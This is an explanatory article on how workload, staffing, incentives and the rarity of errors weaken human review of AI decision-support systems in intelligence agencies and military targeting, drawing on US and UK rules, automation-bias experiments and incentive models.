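# Organisational factors that undermine oversight of AI in security and safety-critical institutions

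## What oversight of AI consists of in an intelligence agency or a military command

Oversight of artificial intelligence is the set of arrangements by which people check, correct, stop or later examine an AI system and the decisions based on it. Intelligence agencies and armed forces need it more than most institutions because their mistakes can kill people, widen a war or put an innocent person under surveillance. They test systems before use, have a person review the output before anyone acts on it, keep records, employ lawyers and inspectors, and answer to legislatures and courts. These arrangements can exist on paper and still fail to catch an error, sometimes because of organisational factors such as how fast people must work, who may refuse, and what happens to those who do.

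### What the systems do

Most AI in these institutions is decision-support software, which sorts, matches, ranks or drafts and leaves the final decision to a person. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied the British case on behalf of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Agencies collect far more calls, messages and images than analysts can go through, so software filters them and passes on what looks relevant. Other tools translate, recognise a speaker's voice, pick objects out of photographs or summarise video, and some assemble a picture of one person's behaviour from many sources. Language models can also help draft the final written assessment.

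Hughes and colleagues argue that a British intelligence agency that doesn't use AI may miss patterns in its own data, and so breach the standard of comprehensive coverage its analysts work to. But AI outputs are probabilities that become unreliable when the data are incomplete or skewed, and it is often hard to see how the system arrived at them.

In a military command, the same techniques help to find things to strike. The usual example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which identifies potential targets in large volumes of military data and moves them into a workflow as recommendations for a commander to decide on. According to Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March 2026 that the whole department had the system, and that staff had previously moved detections by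 hand through eight or nine separate systems.

### The layers of oversight

Oversight begins with testing. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the American directive on autonomous weapons, calls for realistic operational tests and for verification and validation of hardware and software, which check that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Senior officials review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary may waive either review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. Testing the software alone leaves out the people who will use it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives that tests should also cover realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt the system, Military Times reported.

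Once a system is in use, a reviewer must accept, question or reject each output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may be an analyst who confirms a match or an officer who passes a proposed target up to a commander. Only this approval step can stop a particular bad output before it does harm, and officials tend to point to it when criticised. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators in 2026 that humans, not AI, make the lethal decisions. The arrangement may change. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under monitoring, an action goes ahead unless the human steps in. The Pentagon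 told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Logs and audits support oversight after decisions are made. A log lets someone reconstruct who approved what and on which evidence. Across thousands of decisions, it can also expose a fault that no single review would show, such as a model whose accuracy declines as conditions diverge from its training data. It is unclear how much of this record-keeping exists for military AI. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets behind their code, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* makes clear that the instruction concerns writing software, which is separate from targeting. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned at the Lantos hearing that it may be difficult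 to work out afterwards how more complex systems arrived at a recommendation.

The organisation also has offices whose job is to check the others. Military lawyers (judge advocates, in American usage) advise commanders on whether a strike is lawful, and inspectors general audit the department from within. The Pentagon also has a division for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, reported in October 2026 that this division had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). UA.News' *GAO*, a summary of a Defense News story on the same audit, adds that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025. Pentagon staff attributed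 the gap in meetings to other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

Courts, legislatures and commissioners provide oversight from outside. In Britain, both a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and a tribunal hears complaints against the agencies. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises surveillance for foreign intelligence. These bodies mainly consider whether an agency may collect and use material, rather than how a model ranked it. Legislatures can ask about the ranking if they learn enough to do so. Congress receives an annual report on civilian casualties, but the law behind the report doesn't specifically require the Pentagon to identify whether AI contributed to an incident. One provision in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the defence secretary to notify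 the defence committees of any waiver under the autonomous weapons directive within 30 days and give the reasons.

These layers depend on one another. An auditor can see only what the approval screen captured and the log recorded. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had picked out the school in Minab, Iran, that a missile struck on the first day of the war, and only people inside the Pentagon could answer.

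### The main rules and whether they are in force

In the United States, the central text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Under the directive, weapon systems must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The group also noticed that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which marks an obligation in legal drafting, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was due to the department's style guide.

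The directive's scope is the bigger difficulty for decision-support software. It covers weapons and excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that proposes targets to a staff but fires nothing seems to be excluded, in which case the two senior reviews do not apply to it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right and that the directive should cover it.

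The Pentagon's broader AI guidance has less force. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets of responsible AI, which stress department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, noted that it is a memo and not a department instruction. Her team surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample covered ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for the department, but it shows that a project can go forward before its officials know who will monitor the system.

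Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 text of the directive remained in effect. On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No updated text seems to have been published, so the 2023 wording is still the one to cite, with a warning that a replacement is due. The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, and the associated guidance. It retains duties to test and leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use "at every level of command". Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, read the memorandum as placing accountability within the military chain of command and not with external regulators.

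Britain's counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", and a wider ministry policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Version 1.1 of the directive, from November 2024, appears to be current. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, cites it as the governing text in an article from September 2025 or later, and nothing points to a newer version, but this is weaker evidence than confirmation from the ministry. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Under all of these texts, somebody in the chain of command has to decide case by case what "appropriate" means.

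The European Union's AI Act is more specific but mostly irrelevant to these institutions. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. But Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses it. The duty does not yet apply to civilian systems either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. For a military command or an intelligence agency, the Act is useful as an example of how a legislature can specify what an overseer must be able to do.

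### Formal and effective oversight

Formal oversight, the kind that rules prescribe, is effective only if it would catch and stop an error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. They argue that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. Giving people responsibility without these means creates an illusion of control. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make a similar point about organisations that keep a human in the loop who lacks time, evidence or authority. Both papers set out frameworks, but neither measures how often this happens.

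Put together, and with one addition, these arguments yield five conditions for effective oversight at the point of approval:

1. The reviewer has time to look at the evidence behind an output, given everything else in the queue.
2. The reviewer has the information to judge it, including where the data came from, how old they are and what speaks against the conclusion.
3. The reviewer is competent, both in the subject and in the ways this kind of system goes wrong.
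4. The reviewer has the authority to reject the output, and the rejection holds.
5. The reviewer can reject it without paying for it later, in appraisals, postings or standing with colleagues.

The last of these is the addition, and it is separate from authority. A person may have full authority to refuse and still have good reason to expect that doing so will end their career.

Staff can follow a rule requiring human approval without meaningfully reviewing the AI's output. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses software to match voices on intercepted calls to recordings of known arms dealers. An analyst must approve every match before the name goes on a watchlist. The analyst on shift has 300 matches to clear in eight hours, or about a minute and a half each. Her screen shows a name and a score of 0.93, but not that the reference recording is eleven years old and barely audible.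 She doesn't speak the language on the call. She can press "confirm" or "return", but a returned match goes to her team leader, who confirms it to keep the list moving. Her predecessor returned one match in ten and got a poor appraisal for low output. She confirms the match, and the log records her name, the time and her decision. An inspector checking the log would find that a human had approved the match, as the rule requires.

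The agency has kept its rule, but none of the five conditions is met. Fixing just one wouldn't do much. If the analyst had an hour for each match, she would still be listening to a language she can't follow, and the team leader would still reverse the decisions of an analyst who understood it.

### Accuracy and bias are separate questions

People often confuse two other questions with the organisational one, and the first is whether the model is accurate. If the voice software is right 95 times in 100, about 15 of the day's 300 matches are false. A model that is right 99 times in 100 would cut that to three. Accuracy determines how many errors reach the analyst, and the five conditions affect how many of those get past her. The organisation also affects whether anyone finds out how accurate the model is. If reviewers confirm everything, the records show perfect agreement between analysts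 and software, and a manager could easily mistake that for proof that the software works.

The individual reviewer may also have automation bias, a well-studied tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. A rough way to tell this apart from an organisational failure is to imagine a stubborn sceptic in the analyst's place. With the same queue, screen and team leader, the sceptic would still let false matches reach the watchlist. If the original analyst had an hour, the audio, knowledge of the language and the power to make a rejection stick, and she still confirmed everything, bias would be the likelier explanation. Real cases will usually involve both, because a reviewer who has no time to check, and who rarely learns that a match was false, has every reason to start trusting the score. The distinction matters because managers who blame bias will probably send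 her on a training course and leave the queue at 300.

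## How speed and volume of work weaken review

The analyst had a minute and a half for each of the 300 voice matches because that was the length of the shift divided by the number of matches in the queue. Nobody had decided that this was enough time. AI leaves reviewers even less time per item, because software can lengthen the queue at almost no cost while a person still reads, listens and compares at the old speed.

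### Operational pressure, urgency and understaffing

Operational pressure is demand for faster decisions, or more of them, that competes with the time needed to check them. A unit can gauge this pressure by comparing the hours needed to check all the required decisions properly with the hours its reviewers have. The pressure starts well before the two are equal, because reviewers also need time for breaks, handovers and the occasional case that takes unusually long.

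A single decision is urgent when waiting would itself do harm. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is about to leave a building when nobody knows where he will go next. A short check may be right there, because whoever decides has to weigh the risk of a mistake against the harm of losing him. The analyst, however, could spend an hour on any one of her matches without harm, and she hurries only because 299 others are waiting. In a real command, urgency and volume often occur together, and a manager can easily describe a quota as an emergency. It helps to ask what would be lost if each item waited until tomorrow.

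Understaffing, which means having too few people for a given workload, is one cause of operational pressure. Hiring fixes it as long as the workload does not grow. With ten analysts on the shift instead of one, each match would get 16 minutes. But if the agency then feeds ten times as many calls into the software, each of the ten analysts will again have only 96 seconds per match.

### Rasmussen's model of drift towards the boundary

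*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation fails economically, beyond another the workload is more than staff will bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

Rules leave many choices open, so people constantly try small variations in how they do the job. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers steadily push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to reduce their effort. These pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overload, towards the only remaining limit, that of safe performance. This can happen without anyone being careless. Rasmussen called operators' violations of formal rules "quite rational" given their workload and timing, and he pointed out that civil servants can strike by following every rule.

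Hazardous organisations guard against error with several layers of defence, and Rasmussen thought these layers made the drift harder to see. If one layer weakens, nothing happens, because the others still hold. Each layer can therefore decay for years under pressure to save money, and the safety of one person's shortcut comes to depend on shortcuts other people are taking elsewhere. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, where each department was saving time or money locally and none could see how its choices combined with the others'. Passenger managers accepted excess numbers, truck companies routinely overloaded, operations managers pushed to save time and moved the ship to a port with an unsuitable berth, and the crew had fallen into unsafe working habits.

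Layers of this kind surround AI in a military command. The analyst knows that a lawyer will review the target, and the lawyer assumes that the analyst has identified the building. An army faces no market pressure, but a commander's demand for more targets can have the same effect as cost pressure in a shipping company. The time spent on each check is the easiest thing to cut, because it can shrink a little every week without anything visibly going wrong.

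Rasmussen drew on field studies and on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. His evidence is limited because the court reports don't cover organisations that drifted some way and then stopped. His model explains how a sound arrangement can decay while everyone does their normal work, but it doesn't show how fast this happens, and a commander can't use it to judge how close a unit is to the limit of safe operation.

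### The capacity arithmetic

Suppose a decision-support system produces 1,000 proposals in 24 hours and ten reviewers are always on duty, which requires at least thirty people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers have 240 working hours between them, or 864 seconds (just over 14 minutes) per proposal. If breaks, briefings and handover take up a quarter of each shift, that falls to under 11 minutes. The commentary in War on the Rocks gives a figure of about 86 seconds, based on the widely cited 1,000 strikes in the opening 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is a tenth of 864 seconds because it assumes decisions are made one at a time, rather than by ten reviewers working in parallel.

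Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on what the check involves. Each proposal might need three one-hour checks to confirm what the object is, find out who else is nearby and assess legality. The work would then take 3,000 hours a day against a capacity of 240. The unit would need 125 reviewers on duty at all times, or it could handle only 80 proposals a day. Even a single one-hour check on each proposal would take more than four times the hours available.

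Matching reviewer hours exactly to the workload wouldn't be enough either, because proposals arrive in bursts. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a check, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If checks average one hour, the average wait is four hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and nineteen hours at 95%. Adding reviewers shortens these waits, but they still rise steeply as reviewers approach full use. A unit that wants both thorough checks and quick answers has to leave some reviewer time idle, which looks like waste in a staffing review.

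An organisation with 240 hours of reviewer time and 3,000 hours of review work can let 920 proposals wait, and its commander will notice the backlog the same day. Otherwise, it has four ways to get through the queue faster.

| Choice | What happens to the 1,000 proposals | What the log then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten | Reviewers make all three checks, at 288 seconds each | 3,000 completed checks, with nothing but the short intervals between entries to reveal the haste |
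| Sample | Reviewers check 80 in full and let 920 through | 80 detailed entries and 920 thin ones, or 1,000 identical approvals if the form has no field for "not sampled" |
| Pool | Reviewers check 80 batches of 12 or 13 | Runs of approvals with the same time and the same wording |
| Skip | Reviewers make one of the three checks on 240 and none on the rest | Blank fields, waivers, or ticks against checks that nobody made |

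Sampling catches few errors. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, a random sample of 80 will contain about four of them, so nearly all the errors go through. Unlike the other methods, though, it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system is wrong, accurate to about one percentage point after a month. Pooling works when the items in a batch are alike but fails on an item that differs from the others, such as a clinic on a list of depots.

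Shortened reviews are the hardest to detect because the log is still complete, as it was for the analyst's matches. Rasmussen's model would also predict them, since they let managers keep up the volume of work and ease the load on staff while leaving formal oversight intact. Disputed press reports describe an extreme case, in which Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza within seconds.

### Experiments on people who review machine advice

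These calculations show how much time people have, but not how they use it. Experimenters who study automation bias usually give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or to the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the recommendation was right.

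After advice from the AI, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more willing to defer to AI with a little familiarity, then less willing with a lot more. Participants changed their answers 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and better-hidden features, so the increase can't be attributed specifically to haste.

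The experiment is weaker evidence about error than its title suggests. It counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Most participants also couldn't tell the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to take advice. In five untimed practice rounds with two possible answers each, they got 2.65 right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They also measured error this time, using the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and the comparison group did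 so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds in which it was wrong, their statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0–21.3%).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The gap could also reflect other differences between the groups. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were common, and came from nine countries. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI, but the model can't adjust for the three years between the two groups' answers or for whatever leads someone to apply to West Point.

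In the paper's experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description carried no information, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Officers who trust a system more when told it has been tested will do well if that is true, but if someone approved the system in a hurry, the same habit would lead officers to carry any mistake in the approval into their own decisions.

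The paper also reports that both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Since the advice was correct in only about half of all rounds, that figure seems to include people who already had the right answer, so it's poor evidence that either group distrusts machines. Kahn and colleagues do describe a real case of misplaced distrust. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, overrode the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner that, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the system had correctly identified as civilian. Haste can push people towards the machine's answer or towards their own fears, and neither aircraft experiment changed the time limit alone to see which is more common.

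### When errors are rare

A reviewer of a good system has to find the occasional error among hundreds of correct outputs. Psychologists have studied this as visual search for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first such experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as targets in baggage X-rays become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that there is no target.

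The effect also holds for experts at their own jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with a visible cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of images with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists, who didn't know which cases had been added, missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of them. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

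The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The six radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, and no real patient would be called back because of their decisions. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists would be expected to try harder for patients who seemed real, which would shrink the gap between the two settings. Their result also matches laboratory experiments in which researchers could change the frequency of targets alone.

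Giving reviewers more time may not stop them from missing rare targets. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also raised false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If the explanation in their title is right, a reviewer given an hour per item could still lose focus.

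If reviewers of the 1,000 proposals missed errors at the rates in Wolfe's first experiment, an AI system that was wrong half the time would produce 500 errors, and 35 would get past them. A system that was wrong once in a hundred would produce ten, and three would get past. The better system is still far safer overall, but its reviewers catch 70% of the errors instead of 93%. A unit that tested its reviewers on exercises full of planted mistakes would measure a catch rate close to 93% and then rely on it in a job where the rate would be closer to 70%. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

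Repetition can also make approval automatic. Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, a government technology unit, describes an example in Military Times: the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. The machine often halted with error messages that explained little, and operators pressed a key to proceed. They did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, so they also pressed the key when the machine really was malfunctioning. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

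### How far the participants stand in for officers and analysts

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect these personnel to differ from anyone else. In their later study, cadets made errors at less than half the public's rate, which undermines this defence. The public's results are best treated as an upper range for people with no training in the task.

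Cadets are closer, but they are about 22 years old and haven't yet served as officers. Their course director invited 529 of them, and 236 took part in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. They judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. Nobody was waiting for their answers, no superior had asked for more, and they hadn't spent months using a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may do better or worse.

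The radiologists resemble working analysts most closely. They had between five and thirty years of experience, they were doing their normal work, and they faced a long run of cases with few real finds. But radiologists don't face an enemy who moves equipment into civilian buildings and puts out decoys. They also look at the image itself, while an analyst may see only a label and a score. The effects probably run in the same direction for intelligence and military staff, but they can't be assumed to be the same size. None of these experiments included a full shift of work with a commander waiting at the end of it.

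### Whether AI frees time for scrutiny

Targeting officers and analysts spend much of their day finding material, copying it between systems and writing it up. Supporters of decision-support software reasonably argue that automating this work leaves people more time for judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand.

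Where the saved time goes can be worked out. If staff have *H* hours in total, must produce *N* decisions, and spend *p* hours preparing each one, the time left for scrutiny of each decision is

*s* = *H*/*N* − *p*

AI lowers *p*, the preparation time per target. Suppose a staff with 240 working hours a day used to spend five hours preparing each target and one hour checking it, which allowed 40 targets a day. Software cuts preparation to half an hour. If the commander still wants 40 targets a day, each can now get five and a half hours of scrutiny. At 160 a day, each gets one hour, as before. At 400 a day, each gets six minutes, a tenth of the original time. The software is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the required output. The saving also disappears if the organisation reduces *H*, the staff hours available, as it does when a cell of twenty replaces a staff of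 two thousand.

The Maven comparison therefore can't settle whether scrutiny improved, because it measures how much work a small staff can get through, not how long anyone spent questioning a proposal. In the Iran campaign, Kahn and colleagues say, the software was a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period, which suggests that much of the time saved went into attacking more targets. This fits Rasmussen's warning that when engineers widen a safety margin, people very likely adapt and use it up, as he said of radar and anti-lock car brakes. But the time saved doesn't always go into more work. An intelligence agency that has to write one assessment a week on a particular country will still have to write one after it buys the software, so the argument that the software frees time for scrutiny is strong there.

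Software also adds a task, because someone has to ask why the system nominated a particular building. The commentary in War on the Rocks concedes that this questioning can take up the time the machine saved.

### Preserving review or redesigning it

According to that commentary, Western armed forces can't keep their present form of human review and also gain the full speed of AI targeting. It proposes redesigning review with AI's help. Software could bring up relevant precedents, warn that a strike would offend an ally, or argue against every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Governments would agree beforehand which judgements stay with people. In British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser judges whether a strike would be lawful and the policy adviser judges whether it would be wise, and according to the commentary there is no algorithm for the second judgement. The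 departing commander in its example is also in secret ceasefire talks, which a lawful strike would almost certainly wreck.

Software that sorts options for a commander determines which ones the commander sees. People will probably defer to the system more as it improves. After the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, which is hard to do with an opaque system. Dickerson argues that a person whose only function is to approve loses attention and then skill. He calls this arrangement a design failure, worse than no oversight because it creates confidence without giving anyone control. Giving that person an AI adviser wouldn't obviously solve the problem.

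The case for preserving review rests on the claims that people can learn to do it better and that a command can choose how many proposals it accepts. The West Point result offers some support for the first claim, though on a task with a visible right answer. Ten reviewers can give 80 proposals a day three full hours each, so a command that accepts 80 keeps its review intact. Some legitimate targets will escape as a result, and an enemy may not accept the same limit. But a command that takes all 1,000 has given up the three-hour check, whatever its rules prescribe, and is choosing between redesigned review and the four expedients in the table.

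Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor results in aggregate and retrain the system or change the task around it. Systemic oversight doesn't have to keep pace with the queue, but it can't undo strikes already carried out.

A redesign that selects which proposals people review might do better than random sampling. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that a second AI system flags 80 as doubtful, including 40 of the bad ones. Reviewers could give those 80 the full three hours. Half of the flagged proposals would be wrong, and at that rate Evans's radiologists missed only 12%, so reviewers might catch 35 of the 50 errors. A random sample of 80 would contain about four. The result depends almost entirely on the second system, which may share the first's blind spots if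 both learned from the same data. No person would look at the ten bad proposals it failed to flag, and someone would still have to spend hours checking unflagged proposals to find out whether the number was ten or thirty.

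## Incentives that reward approval over scrutiny

A reviewer who has an hour for each item still has to decide whether the hour is worth using. In the voice-matching example, the rule required analysts to check every match, but their appraisals measured only how many they cleared.

An incentive is what a person expects to gain or lose by each choice open to them. In an agency or an army, incentives are mostly appraisals, postings, promotion and the good opinion of colleagues, and rarely money, since pay goes with rank. Orders differ from incentives because they set out what someone must do whether or not it benefits them. Culture is the habits and beliefs that colleagues share about how to do the job, and it can outlast any reward. Changing the appraisal form is one way to tell incentives from culture. If analysts start returning doubtful matches once nobody counts their output, the incentive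 was holding them back. If they still confirm everything a year later, the cause is more likely habit or trust in the software. Incentives and culture are hard to separate in an old office, where staff have long copied the habits of whoever got promoted.

### Rewarding volume while hoping for care

In his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the American management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations often reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage. In one of his examples, American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, while those in Vietnam went home at the end of a fixed tour, which gave the soldiers in Vietnam more reason to stay out of trouble than to win. In another, a doctor can call a healthy patient sick or a sick patient well. The second mistake can end in a lawsuit and the first usually has little consequence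 for the doctor, so doctors lean towards treatment, though everyone hopes they will avoid both. Reviewers of AI output can also err in two directions, and in the voice-matching agency only returning a match has a drawback that the reviewer is sure to notice.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a mathematical model to work out when a reward for one task damages another. An employee divides limited effort between two tasks. The employer can measure one, such as the number of matches cleared, but not the other, such as how carefully she checked them. Let *a* be the reward for a unit of effort spent on clearing and *b* the reward for a unit spent on checking. If *a* is greater than *b*, she gains by moving effort from checking to clearing until no checking is left. She will do both only if *a* = *b*. Since the employer can't measure checking, *b* is zero, so *a* must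 be zero too. If checking is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for output, even when it can count output perfectly.

Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so the employee still works for a fixed wage. Up to that amount, employees don't mind how they divide their effort, and the employer can simply ask them to check carefully. A bonus for clearing matches gives them a reason to ignore that request.

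The result is this stark only when all the effort spent on one task is taken from the other. If a careful check also made the next match quicker to clear, a reward for clearing would do less damage. Without the reward, however, staff may clear fewer matches. An agency that can't do without it has to find a way to measure how carefully staff check matches.

### The reviewer's choice as a formula

Suppose a reviewer doubts a proposal and can either approve it or hold it for a proper check. Holding costs her *D*, the delay that counts against her, whether or not the proposal turns out to be wrong. Approving costs her nothing unless the proposal is wrong, which has probability *p*, and someone finds the error and traces it to her, which has probability *q*. She then pays a penalty, *L*. Holding pays only if

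*p* × *q* × *L* > *D*

If *p* is 0.1, *L* is 100 and *D* is 1, one traced error hurts her a hundred times as much as one delay. When *q* is 0.05, the expected loss from approving is 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, half the loss from holding, so she does better to approve. When *q* is 0.5, the expected loss from approving rises to 5, and holding is better for her. The two losses are equal at *q* = 0.1.

The harm to a person wrongly placed on a watchlist doesn't depend on *q*. If the agency also put that harm at 100, the expected harm from approving would be 10, compared with 1 from a delay, and it would want the proposal held every time. At *q* = 0.05, approving is therefore sensible for the analyst but bad for the agency. Tripling *L* would make holding worthwhile for her even at 0.05, but a harsher penalty also gives her more reason to conceal a mistake, which lowers *q*.

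A more accurate model can make the problem worse. If only one proposal in a hundred is wrong, *p* falls to 0.01, and *q* would have to exceed 1 for the reviewer to gain by holding a proposal. She would therefore gain nothing by checking, even if every error were certain to be traced back to her. The studies of rare targets showed that reviewers of accurate systems miss errors even when they are trying to find them, and the formula adds a reason why they might stop trying.

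Secrecy lowers *q*, the chance that someone finds the error and traces it to the reviewer. The agency's log holds the analyst's name, so tracing is easy and *q* depends almost entirely on whether anyone finds the error. In ordinary work, outsiders find many of the errors, such as when a customer complains or a patient comes back. A man on a secret watchlist may never learn why officials stop him at airports, so he can't tell them that the voice on the call wasn't his. After an air strike, the people who knew what the building was may be dead or on the other side of a war. At the congressional hearing that Military Times covered, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. If it seldom checks, *q* is low for every officer who approves a target.

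Most reviewers also care about harm that nobody will trace to them. Let *C* be the burden on the reviewer of knowing that she put an innocent person on the list. Holding is then the better choice for her if *p* × (*q* × *L* + *C*) > *D*. With *C* at 10, she holds even when *q* is 0.05, because the left side is 1.5. Secret organisations therefore depend heavily on reviewers' conscience, which may wear down. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, published by Tech Policy Press, a researcher on judgement in automated work argues that people slowly lose the capacity to resist a system's suggestions, especially when the burden of questioning the system outweighs the apparent benefit of checking.

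### False compliance reports in the US Army

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), the best-known account of officers making this kind of calculation, examines how US Army officers cope with more mandatory tasks than they can do. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had 256 days available for 297 days of required training. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing to deploy could complete everything required of them, yet units reported that they had done so.

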